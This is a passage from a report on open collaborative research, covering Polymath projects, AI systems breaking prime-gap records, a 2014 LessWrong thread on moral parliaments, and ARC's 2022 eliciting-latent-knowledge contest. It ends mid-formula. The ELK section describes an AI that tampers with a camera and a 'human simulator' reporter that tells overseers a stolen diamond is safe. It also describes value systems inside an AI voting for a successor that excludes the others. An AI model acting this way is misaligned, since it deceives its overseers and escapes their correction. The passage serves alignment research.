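On a strict reading, five of the sixteen projects (1, 8, 13, 14 and 15) achieved their goals. This count depends on how the organisers worded the goals. Projects 8 and 15 aimed to improve a numerical bound, so any progress counted as success. If Polymath8's goal had been to prove the twin prime conjecture, which requires a gap of 2, the same work would have counted as a stalled project with a useful partial result.

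Starting with a plan of attack did not guarantee success either. Polymath12 had one, which is a better start than most conceptual problems get, and it still stalled. The project worked on Rota's basis conjecture, which predicts that any n bases of an n-dimensional space can be written as the rows of a square grid so that every column is also a basis. The proposal on the polymath blog included a lemma from 1995, the question of how much more one could get out of it, and several variants of the conjecture. The organiser was less optimistic that the variants would help with the conjecture itself.

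### What Polymath5 left for Tao

Polymath5 was busier than Polymath1. Gargiulo and colleagues counted 2,586 posts by 107 people between December 2009 and September 2012. The project worked on a question Paul Erdős had asked about sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step d, one can add up the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. Erdős asked whether some sequence keeps all these sums, for every d, within a single fixed limit, and he conjectured that none does, whatever the limit. Alternating +1 and −1, for example, fails because with d = 2 every term is −1, so the total falls without limit.

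The problem is hard because the sums of some sequences grow very slowly. In one such sequence, the nth term is +1 if n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, −1 if it leaves remainder 2, and the same as term n/3 if n is a multiple of 3. The sum of the first n terms equals the number of 1s in n written in base 3. It first reaches 3 at n = 13 (111 in base 3) and does not reach 10 until n = 29,524. A proof has to show that the sums grow without limit even for sequences like this one.

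This sequence is completely multiplicative, which means that the term in position mn is the term in position m times the term in position n. The sum with step d therefore equals the ordinary running total multiplied by the term in position d. That term is +1 or −1, so all the steps give sums of the same size, and only the running total matters.

The Polymath5 participants showed that it is enough to study completely multiplicative sequences. If some sequence keeps all its sums within a limit, then there is also a random completely multiplicative sequence for which the average squared size of the running totals stays bounded. Its values can be any complex numbers of size 1, rather than only +1 and −1. The construction starts with the numbers built from a fixed list of primes, such as 2 and 3. Each has the form 2^a × 3^b, so the original sequence assigns a value to each point (a, b) of a grid.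 Fourier analysis expresses these values as a mixture of waves. Each wave is completely multiplicative, because multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. The squared strengths of the waves add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of picking each wave as the random sequence.

The participants had turned a question about every step at once into a question about running totals, but they could not show that the totals must grow. They also looked for the longest sequence whose sums never go above 2 or below -2, and found one with 1,124 terms. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer search to show that the maximum is 1,160. That settled the question for a limit of 2 but gave little help with a limit of 3, let alone with all limits. The sequence length therefore measured progress on a side question, whereas the number that participants tracked in Polymath8 was the result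 itself.

Polymath5 was missing a result that came from outside the project. In 2015 Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł proved a theorem on how multiplicative sequences behave over short stretches. Tao was working on its consequences when Uwe Stroinski, a reader of his blog, commented that they might be connected to the Erdős problem. That September Tao posted a proof that begins with Polymath5's reduction.

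The sum over any stretch of a sequence is the difference between two running totals. If the totals never exceed 5 in size, the sum over a stretch never exceeds 10 in size, so its square is at most 100. Tao showed that nearby terms of a completely multiplicative sequence are almost uncorrelated, on a suitable average, unless the sequence closely resembles a periodic one. When terms are uncorrelated, the average squared sum over a stretch of 200 terms is about 200, as in a random walk. This is more than 100, so the totals cannot have stayed within 5. A longer stretch rules out any larger limit in the same way. A separate argument shows that the totals also grow without limit for sequences that do resemble periodic ones, such as the base-3 example.

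The reduction was thus usable as a module three years after the project's discussion had ended. This is an imperfect test, because Tao had taken part in Polymath5 and already knew its results, as an outsider would not. More participation might not have saved the project, because the theorem it needed had not yet been proved in 2012. Two specialists later proved it while working on other questions.

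### Gowers's approach to P versus NP

Polymath9 was motivated by an even more famous problem, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check but may be hard to find. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to be different. One way to prove this would be to find a problem in NP that no small circuit of simple logical operations can solve.

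Gowers spent part of the summer of 2013 on an idea for such a proof and made it public that autumn. The idea came from a theorem about infinite games in which two players take turns choosing digits forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that one of the players always has a winning strategy if the set is Borel, meaning that it can be built from simple sets by certain basic operations. His proof replaces the game with a larger one in which the players make richer moves but the winning condition is simple. A winning strategy for the larger game then yields one for the original.

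In a game with finitely many moves, one player always has a winning strategy, so the theorem itself can't be used to separate easy problems from hard ones. Gowers turned instead to its method of proof. A small circuit builds a complicated function from simple ones, much as basic operations build a Borel set. He hoped to show that any function with a small circuit has a reasonably small "larger game" and that some function in NP does not, which would prove that P and NP are different.

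The work did depend on Gowers's own developing idea. P versus NP is a fixed problem, but the participants were investigating a new property of functions, which Gowers had proposed because he thought it might separate functions that are easy to compute from those that are hard. Before contributing, a reader had to learn his definitions and judge whether they were the right ones. If they were wrong, P versus NP gave little guidance on how to fix them. In Polymath1, by contrast, the equal-slices measure soon proved useful because it made a lemma true.

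This is the numbered project most like a conceptual alignment problem. It had a precise ultimate target and a leading mathematician, Gowers, who explained his thinking in public, but it ended without a proof. One case is not enough to show that it failed because it depended on Gowers, especially since every other approach to P versus NP has also failed.

### Explanations for stalling

According to Polymath, several projects started with an intensity comparable to that of the first, then stalled as promising ideas met obstacles that seemed insuperable and attention fell below a critical mass. The obstacles and the loss of attention are hard to separate, since people tend to leave a discussion that isn't making progress. Polymath8 suggests a reason they might stay. Tao had a research project that he expected to take months or years, whereas ten minutes' work on prime gaps gave him a chance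 of briefly holding the world record. Maynard also mentioned clear numerical progress and several ways of making small improvements at any given time. Projects on union-closed sets or sunflowers offered fewer small, visible gains on the main question.

The distribution of work does not explain much about why some projects stalled. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of contributors wrote 80 per cent of the posts in Polymath1, 5, 8 and 15, while in Polymath4 the most active fifth did. Work was therefore as concentrated in Polymath5, which stalled, as in Polymath1 and Polymath8, which did not. Occasional contributors to Polymath5 also produced more posts that introduced new concepts and influenced the later discussion than those in the other projects, but this was evidently not enough to finish the proof.

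The study covers only projects that led to a peer-reviewed publication, so it provides little evidence about stalling in general. It leaves out the projects on polytopes, sunflowers, union-closed sets and Rota's conjecture, which would be the natural comparison. As in Polymath1, the number of posts rose more than proportionally with the number of active people. The rise was steepest in Polymath8, where days with twice as many active people had about three times as many posts, compared with about 2.3 times as many in Polymath4. This fits the idea that, with labour divided, results from one group gave the others something to do, although the doubt about cause and effect applies here too.

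### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 Tao and others began an open project on a problem they had chosen because it suited a large group. The problem concerns operations that combine two things into one, as addition does. An equational law is a rule that such an operation might obey, such as the commutative law (the order of the two things does not matter) or the associative law (grouping does not matter). There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The participants wanted to know, for each pair of laws, whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second.

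Rock, paper, scissors answers one such question by showing that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The operation takes two throws and returns the winner, or the shared throw if they match. It is commutative because the order of the throws doesn't affect the result, so rock and paper give paper either way. It is not associative because grouping can change the result. (Rock and paper) and scissors becomes paper and scissors, which gives scissors, while rock and (paper and scissors) becomes rock and scissors, which gives rock. Anyone can check this counterexample in a minute.

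With 4,694 laws there are 22,028,942 such questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, reports that the project had answered all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, because the rest followed by transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) and a symmetry between left and right. Small finite examples disproved a large share of the false ones. Perhaps two dozen were much harder and required special constructions. The hardest took several months, and its formal refutation needed more than 4,000 lines of code.

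The participants wrote their results in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify a proof. Bolan and colleagues contrast this with the Polymath projects, where human moderators had to review and combine the contributions, which people could not have done for over twenty million statements. With Lean, a contributor did not have to persuade anyone of a result or be known to the organisers. Bolan and colleagues also stress that the problem divided well, since different people could develop different techniques, each of which filled in a different part of the table of implications.

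This project comes close to having all six features at full strength. The target and the check were exact, every answer was a separate module, and each answer stayed useful whatever happened to the rest. Partway through, the participants added a second goal, to answer the same questions for operations on finite sets. They settled all of these except one implication and its mirror image, on which nearly all their methods failed. Leaving those two unsettled did not affect the other results.

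Because the organisers selected the problem for these qualities, its success is better evidence of what a crowd can do with a suitable problem than of how many problems are suitable. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide which statement is worth proving, which took little debate in this project but might be most of the work when defining honesty or agency.

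### AI solvers and shared problems

Polymath8's bound of 246 stood for twelve years, until several parties improved on it within a week. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that Julia Stadlmann had worked for about two years on combining earlier techniques. She published a bound of 240 on 31 August 2026, partly because of reports that OpenAI was working on something similar. theHigherGeometer (2026) had repeated a rumour to that effect on a social network for mathematicians on 22 August. Within three days of her publication, the company Axiom Math had used her ideas in an automated theorem-proving system to reach 212. Anthropic announced 188, and OpenAI 186.

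OpenAI's result came from Weijie Su, a statistician at the company. In an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, he said he had begun on 15 August with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. By his own account, he reached 186 before Stadlmann published. He did not regard 186 as a major mathematical advance. The model had worked within the sieve framework of Maynard and Tao and found ways to use it more fully. He expected others to lower the number again soon.

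In one respect this resembles how Polymath8 lowered Zhang's number in 2013. But the Polymath participants explained each step in public as they took it. Zhang had also published a finished result and left the optimisation to others, while Stadlmann was still exploring what her method could do. Chip.pl reports that mathematicians thought Axiom's 212 was close to what she could have reached herself with more time and computing power.

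On 8 September, Tao (2026) drew a general warning from the episode. He wrote that AI tools had flattened the difficulty of many areas, while the companies did not disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions. As a result, nobody could see a clear boundary between problems AI can and cannot solve, and promising problems had become the scarce resource. He argued that even a rumour that someone was working on one could set off a large AI effort before the original project could reach its full potential. Researchers might therefore stop sharing promising directions. Elsewhere in the thread, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao wrote that good open problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Three days later he and 24 other Fields medallists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which objects to AI companies' use of mathematical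 problems as a benchmark.

If Tao is right about this change, the public record that Gowers relied on in Polymath still protects credit for an idea, but not the time a person needs to develop it. The features that made prime gaps so suitable for a crowd (a published method, a number to improve and a reliable way to check the result) also make a problem easy to hand to an AI system. A problem that still lacks a good framing is harder to hand over.

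The evidence for a general retreat from sharing is thin so far. Stadlmann responded to the rumour by publishing sooner, not by withholding her work. In October, EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reported that a release of several hundred AI-written manuscripts had upset some junior researchers' projects. That is a stronger reason to keep quiet. An example in favour of sharing came in late 2025, when people and AI tools together solved one of Erdős's problems. Tao was struck by how much the solution had depended on a diverse set of people, literature and tools. In a passage quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, he said that only the combined efforts of all the contributors had brought the key inputs together within 48 hours.

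By November, the range of problems AI could help solve had widened much further. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, as described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In 2009, Gowers had used this problem as his example of one too hard for people to share good ideas about. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had accepted it. Other mathematicians can now use the theorem as a module, but they expect to spend months working out what they can learn from the proof. Polymath's participants valued understanding Zhang's argument as well as improving his number, so a verified proof would achieve only part of what they wanted.

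### A Polymath with AI participants

Some mathematicians would rather bring AI systems into open projects than compete with them. *Polymath Plus AI*, which Kalai wrote with Hajaj and Kaminer (2026), describes the AI project he was planning, a pilot with a couple of problems. The idea came from Hajaj, who works at Google Research. The organisers would describe a problem on a blog and invite AI agents to post in the comments. Their standard prompt asks for three or four paragraphs at a time, which may contain a new idea, a remark on somebody else's comment, a proof, a counterexample or a computer experiment. Gowers asked people for almost the same kinds of contributions in 2009.

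Hajaj also foresees later stages in which AI helps run the site by reviewing and moderating others' posts. The blog pilot does not include this, so people would still have to sort the contributions, which had already become a bottleneck when only humans commented. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a separate platform, with a different team, on which AI would suggest ideas, manage discussions and check proofs.

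Kalai's notice of the pilot on the Polymath blog has already attracted the kind of comment a moderator would have to deal with. In June a reader announced there that a program and a theorem certified in Lean had made the Riemann hypothesis obsolete. Lean can confirm that such a theorem follows from its definitions, but somebody has to read the theorem to determine whether it has anything to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

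## A Polymath-style thread on moral uncertainty in 2014

In 2014, users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, tried Polymath's rules on a conceptual problem. The opening post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, invited readers to formalise a proposal by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord for deciding what to do without knowing which moral theory is true. The designers of an AI system would face a version of this problem if they were unsure which values to build in. The thread bears more directly on this report's question than the mathematical projects do, because its organisers deliberately applied Polymath's approach to a problem that had no agreed formal statement.

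### The parliamentary model

Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident in egoism, the view that they should pursue their own interests, and 10 per cent confident in total utilitarianism, the view that they should maximise everyone's welfare. If they simply follow the more probable theory, they ignore a view they think may well be right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that they instead imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, here 90 egoists and 10 utilitarians. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The utilitarians can trade their influence on most issues for support on the few they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

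With ordinary majority voting, the 90 egoists would have no need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each issue and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small party has something to offer in a bargain. In reality, the option with the most votes always wins.

Bostrom admitted that the model was far from complete or formal. He wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had no full definition of it, and he had not said who would set the agenda. The thread's organisers asked what properties the model should have, exactly how the delegates should negotiate, and whether there are rival models that some good formalisation would provably beat. They borrowed Polymath's rules about posting small insights and announcing any long spell of private work. They also asked people to read each other charitably,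 so that it would be safe to be wrong.

While looking for a solution, participants in the 2014 thread also had to decide what properties it should have. Polymath1 had no counterpart to this question.

### Proposed requirements

One commenter said a satisfactory model should represent theories as delegates with preferences over policies, let those delegates concede minor points to win vital ones, and restrict deceit and other dirty tricks. Another argued that the strength of the delegates' preferences had to count. Suppose somebody on their deathbed has a single decision left to make. One theory holds that option A is vastly worse than option B, while a slightly more probable theory holds that A is a tiny bit better. The parliament chooses A because the delegates have nothing else to trade.

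A participant used a version of Bostrom's example to show that rankings alone cannot capture strength of preference. In it, the utilitarian and the egoist rank the same options in opposite orders. They might settle on giving away 40 per cent of income and otherwise behaving selfishly, or on giving nothing and being kind to strangers. The utilitarian would much prefer the donation, but the rankings do not show by how much. Adding an option, such as giving 39.9 per cent, could also shift the compromise.

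Delegates therefore seem to need numerical utilities, which fit some moral theories poorly. For example, a person who refuses to lie even to prevent ten later lies is not adding up the badness of lies. Participants suggested letting such a theory score each whole course of action 1 if acceptable and 0 if not, or treating its delegates as a bloc that never bargains. Such a bloc would dictate every decision once it held more than half the seats.

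### Candidate mechanisms

The most detailed voting scheme in the thread has 100 members and ten bills. The members know the order of the votes and each other's utilities, and they negotiate before voting begins. Others replied that the members would then also have a reason to bargain over the order. The bills might depend on each other. A member who objects to eating people but not cows would support a ban on eating people, but would oppose it if an earlier bill had declared that cows are people.

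Another participant tried to predict how rational delegates would trade votes. Each would exaggerate to get a better deal, so all trades would become one vote for one vote. Each would then trade away every vote except those on the issue that mattered most to them, leaving the parliament a collection of single-issue lobbies. The participant noted that this resembles real politics. Somebody replied by proposing to stipulate that delegates cannot hide their true utilities. They also considered one-for-one trading a flaw, since a delegate with little to offer should be able to offer more votes.

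The most productive suggestion was to replace voting with bargaining theory. In a bargaining problem, each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if the parties don't agree. The Nash bargaining solution selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If one agreement gives two parties gains of 4 and 1 and another gives them 3 and 2, it selects the second, because the product is 6 rather than 4. Doubling all of one party's numbers doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, so nobody has to compare the two parties' units. This is useful for moral theories, which have no common unit.

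However, moral theories have no obvious fallback. One participant proposed the outcome without trade, in which the person follows each theory with a probability equal to their credence that it is true. Others suggested the worst outcome for each theory, or the conduct of a typical person, who is kind to family, tells white lies and does not commit murder.

### Objections to the parliament

A parliament that takes up one decision at a time can make choices that form a cycle. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks the options A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three theories prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The delegates have nothing to trade when they consider only one decision, so the parliament chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The commenter who raised this thought that the delegates should negotiate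 before they know which decisions will come up.

Participants in two Boston workshops had encountered a different problem, which they called ensemble stability. The workshops were part of MIRIx, a programme of local groups linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on agent foundations. Suppose an AI system gives equal representation to five value systems and is about to build a more powerful successor. Three of the five could vote for a successor that represents only those three, permanently excluding the other two. The participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A special rule for building successors would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which they thought would be hard to write.

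One reply compared this to a majority forming a permanent bloc, and suggested that Bostrom's imaginary lottery might help. Before the delegates know which exclusions somebody will propose, they all have some reason to promise not to support any. But the reply also noted that a delegate might refuse if it expected a chance to lock out its opponents before they could lock it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, worried that a delegate could gain influence by threatening to vote against something that others desperately want. Another user thought threats were only one example of what intelligent delegates might do, especially inside a superintelligent AI system, and suggested replacing the delegates with a fixed algorithm that accepts or rejects deals.

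### Proposals to drop the parliament

Other participants wanted to abandon the analogy altogether. They proposed scoring the available actions under each theory, putting the scores on a common scale (normalisation), and taking the action with the highest average score, weighted by credence. Philosophers call this general approach maximising expected choiceworthiness. One way to normalise is to divide each theory's scores by its largest score. Another, which a commenter defended as the most natural, is to give every theory's scores the same variance.

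Normalisation removes the agenda, the threats and the rest of the parliamentary apparatus, possibly without losing anything. One participant suspected that vote trading amounts to some particular rule for normalising preferences, because each theory has limited influence and can only express a strong preference on one issue by giving way on others. If so, the parliament would be an indirect way of averaging the theories' normalised preferences.

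### Bargaining and averaging compared

A user called owencb, evidently the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, tested this suspicion in the thread on a small example. A person has credence *p* in Theory I and 1 − *p* in Theory II. There is an even chance they will have to choose between A and B, and an even chance they will have to choose between C and D. Under Theory I, A is better than B and C is better than D, and getting A matters twice as much as getting C. Under Theory II, B is better than A and D is better than C, and getting D matters twice as much as getting B.

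The two theories are mirror images, so a normalisation that ignores the names of theories and options must scale them the same way. The values can then be as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory I | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average weighted by credence | 2*p* | 1 − *p* | *p* | 2(1 − *p*) |

The comment gives the average for D as 1 − *p*, but this is a misprint, since its conclusions follow only from 2(1 − *p*). Under averaging, A beats B if *p* is above 1/3, and C beats D if *p* is above 2/3. C and D tie at exactly 2/3.

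For the bargaining solution, let *x* be the chance of choosing A when A is an option, and *y* the chance of choosing C when C is an option. The expected value is *x* + *y*/2 under Theory I and (1 − *x*)/2 + (1 − *y*) under Theory II. If *p* = 2/3, then without trade the person follows Theory I with probability 2/3, so *x* and *y* are both 2/3. The fallback values are therefore 1 for Theory I and 1/2 for Theory II.

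The natural trade is for Theory II to give up B in return for more of D. Raising *x* and lowering *y* by the same small amount *e* benefits both theories by *e*/2, so they should continue until *x* reaches 1 or *y* reaches 0. If *y* is 0, Theory I gets at most 1, which is no better than its fallback. A bargain that benefits both theories must therefore have *x* = 1. Cotton-Barratt assumed this without proof and said it would be good to check.

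With *x* = 1, Theory I gains *y*/2 and Theory II gains 1/2 − *y*. The product of these gains is zero when *y* is 0 or 1/2 and largest halfway between, at *y* = 1/4. The bargain is therefore to choose A with certainty in one decision and C with probability 1/4 in the other.

This calculation gives the two theories equal bargaining power, although one is twice as probable as the other. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant who had defended equal power reconsidered. If Theory I has twice as many delegates and the product includes every delegate's gain, Theory I's gain appears in the product twice as often as the other theory's. This is equivalent to raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence, so the quantity to maximise becomes (*y*/2)^(2/3) × (1/2 − *y*)^(1/3). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 2/(3*y*) = 1/(3(1/2 − *y*)), so 1 − 2*y* = *y* and *y* = 1/3.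 The more probable theory does better than before, but D remains twice as likely as C.

At *p* = 2/3 the two methods do not clearly conflict, because averaging is indifferent between C, D and any mixture of them. They do conflict just above 2/3. At *p* = 0.7, averaging chooses C outright, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, while bargaining gives C a chance of 0.325 with equal power and 0.415 with power proportional to credence. If these are vote shares in Bostrom's parliament, where the option with the most votes wins, D wins in both cases. Bargaining is therefore not equivalent to averaging under any normalisation that treats the two theories symmetrically.

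### The reply from Harsanyi's theorem

The calculation did not fully settle the question. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and its members all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group maximises some weighted sum of its members' utilities. Cotton-Barratt inferred that the bargained outcome would, after the fact, match some normalisation. But the normalisation might have to change with the theories in the parliament and the credences in them, and he doubted that this should still be called a rule for normalising preferences.

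The example supports his claim. When *p* is 0.7, the bargained outcome maximises a weighted sum only if Theory I counts exactly twice as much as Theory II. The credences already favour Theory I by 7 to 3, so the normalisation has to enlarge Theory II's values by a factor of 7/6. When *p* is 0.9, the factor is 4.5. A theory's scale seems a poor measure of how much is at stake according to that theory if it depends on how probable the theory is. These weights also make C and D tie, so every mixture of the two maximises the weighted sum, which gives no reason to pick the bargained one.

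Harsanyi's theorem also assumes Independence, an axiom of expected utility that Nash bargaining violates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show that the Nash solution can strictly prefer a lottery between two equally ranked options to either option. The Nash solution therefore differs from every version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Hänni and Popper (2023), in a draft called *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that any rational procedure for a single decision must be equivalent to maximising a weighted sum. The two results are mathematically compatible. Somebody who thinks that rationality requires Independence can reject Nash bargaining because of the violation, but a supporter of bargaining can drop the axiom instead.

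### What would count as the right model

Anyone who knows some calculus can check the value of 1/4 in a few minutes. Like the participants in Polymath1, the participants in this thread had a quick way to check such steps, although they did not always use it. In another example, two theories have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and their possible utilities *x* and *y* satisfy *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1. A commenter reported that bargaining from zero, with nine delegates against one, gives the theories about 0.98 and 0.16. Maximising *x*⁹*y* actually gives about 0.95 and 0.32. The commenter concluded that this method is worse for the less probable theory than equal bargaining from the no-trade point, which gives it about 0.29. With the correct values it is better, but nobody in the thread pointed out the error.

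No calculation could show which model was right. The example proves that bargaining and averaging disagree about C and D, but people can count this for or against bargaining, depending on which model they prefer. Polymath1 could test its equal-slices measure on an agreed theorem, whereas the participants in this thread had only intuitions about particular cases, and they disagreed about some of these. For example, one of them was not convinced that a person's choice between two options should be unaffected by what other options are available.

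The commenter who wanted to replace the delegates with an algorithm saw the difficulty most clearly. Computer scientists can prove that an algorithm always achieves the best score on some criterion, but the commenter wrote that being able to formalise the score the participants wanted to maximise "would be equivalent to solving the problem". The commenter proposed writing several formal descriptions of the problem, working out which best fits people's intuitions, and only then looking for an algorithm that provably solves it. A Polymath project might well be suited to finding the algorithm, but the conceptual part is choosing among the descriptions, and the thread did not get that far.

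The thread was also a rather small trial of Polymath's methods. Nobody drew the replies together, as Gowers and Tao had done in Polymath1, or turned the bargaining example into the next question for everyone. Weak organisation, as well as the problem itself, could therefore explain the lack of a result. The later history of the model is useful evidence because specialists worked on the same problem with far more time.

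### The later papers

In September 2019, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether any thorough discussion of moral parliaments existed. They knew of the 2014 thread but wanted something better, and had found no paper that worked the idea out. By then, the philosopher Hilary Greaves had given a talk on it. Her slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, describe Bostrom's proposal as underspecified and make it precise with the Nash bargaining solution. She weights theories by credence and uses the no-trade outcome as the fallback, as participants in the thread had suggested.

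Greaves also noticed a defect that the thread had missed. If a person gives even a little credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, no option counts as a gain on that theory. The product of the gains is then zero for every option, so the method can hardly recommend anything.

In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dropped voting and studied bargaining alone. They left the choice of fallback open because they found no uniquely compelling candidate. In one of their examples, Jenny is torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate money to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people nearby. The donation is the more important choice under utilitarianism, while the killing is more important under common-sense morality.

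If Jenny treats these as two separate problems, then under Nash bargaining she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one problem with four options, she should fund the prevention of extinction and let the two die, which gives each theory 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. The recommendation therefore depends on how she divides up her decisions. To avoid this entirely, she would have to consider all the choices of her life at once, which is impractical.

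Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the method favours gambles too readily. Many people who are unsure whether to give to a charity for the poor or one for animals would like to split the money. Nash bargaining can recommend a split, but it rates giving the whole sum to one charity, chosen by a suitably weighted coin, just as highly. They tentatively judge Nash bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but grant that bargaining is somewhat less likely to let an improbable theory with enormous stakes determine the decision.

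Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, returned to voting. They trace the idea to a suggestion by Bostrom in 2006 and say nobody had previously set it down in a formal context. Their preferred version keeps the imaginary lottery, including the deception of the delegates, and lets the delegates trade votes and introduce compromise options. A commenter had sketched a cycle among three theories in 2014, and they regard this cycle as a major theoretical defect. It would disappear if the parliament settled everything in a single session, but that session would be too complex to give practical guidance. They conclude that a complete specification of the model "may be roughly equivalent to solving the problem of ideal governance", which is much the same difficulty the commenter had identified.

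Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 paper credits the thread. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had yet explored applying bargaining theory to moral uncertainty, and a footnote credits Cotton-Barratt with the idea of using the Nash solution. In 2014, he had introduced his calculation by saying that the Nash solution was "suggested in another comment thread". He may still have thought of it independently, since it is the standard solution in bargaining theory. Newberry and Ord thank Cotton-Barratt for a point about compromise options and cite Bostrom's original post, but do not mention the discussion on LessWrong.

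The thread may have influenced the papers through Cotton-Barratt, but other researchers apparently did not use its results as modules. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) wrote that only Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had so far discussed bargaining between theories inside one person. Their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, appeared in a journal in 2024, with an abstract that begins from the parliamentary proposal of "Nick Bostrom and others". The paper leaves open whether bargaining or averaging is better. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) proposed another bargaining method, designed around the intuition that people should divide their resources among theories in proportion to their credence in them. They say no existing account supports this intuition.

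## The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Participants in the 2014 thread could not agree on what a good model of moral uncertainty had to achieve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced a similar difficulty when it opened the ELK problem to the public in January 2022, because it had no formal definition of what an AI system knows. But its researchers thought they could recognise clear cases in which a system gives a wrong answer despite knowing better. They offered prizes for training methods that would avoid all the failures they had described so far.

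### The vault and the two reporters

The vault with the covered camera is a version of an example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the original, the vault protects a diamond, and an AI system operates it because its controls are too complicated for people. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts the video that each possible sequence of actions would produce. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

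People may approve of a video even if the system has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To find out what the predictor represents in such a case, ARC wanted to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, for example when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They can only hope it also answers harder questions correctly.

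At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor may record what is at each point in space, whereas people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and picks the description that fits. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

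The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened, so more training examples of that kind would not separate them. If a robber leaves no visible trace, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies their mistakes.

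Better training examples might help. A person could tamper with the camera, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answer. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But training might then produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would probably not be enough, and that training also had to take account of how the reporter works internally.

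### Builder and breaker

ARC's researchers describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. Each round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training ought to produce in that situation.
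4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the situation makes no sense, or that training would produce the honest reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another situation. Otherwise the builder has to revise the strategy or propose a new one.

A single possible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a strategy. In *My research methodology*, Christiano explains that whether most techniques work depends on what neural networks happen to learn, and that he wants a technique that works whatever they learn. Such a technique may not exist, but the search is fast because researchers can consider many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

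A failure counts only if the breaker argues that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. For example, "The diamond is in the room" is unambiguously wrong if a thief has driven away with the diamond. If somebody has replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the case is too unclear to use.

In most of their situations, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. The predictor's net and the human one may share few variables. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls learning to map between the two models the core difficulty. Real AI systems would be messier, but a strategy that is supposed to work in every case should also work in this simple one.

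### A round on complexity

In one round, the builder starts from the fact that the human simulator has to contain everything people understand about the world, including how one thing bears on another. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, which gives the part of the predictor that corresponds to each human concept. A dictionary sounds simpler than a whole model of the world, so the builder adds a penalty for complexity. Training then looks for the reporter that minimises

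error on the training questions + λ × complexity,

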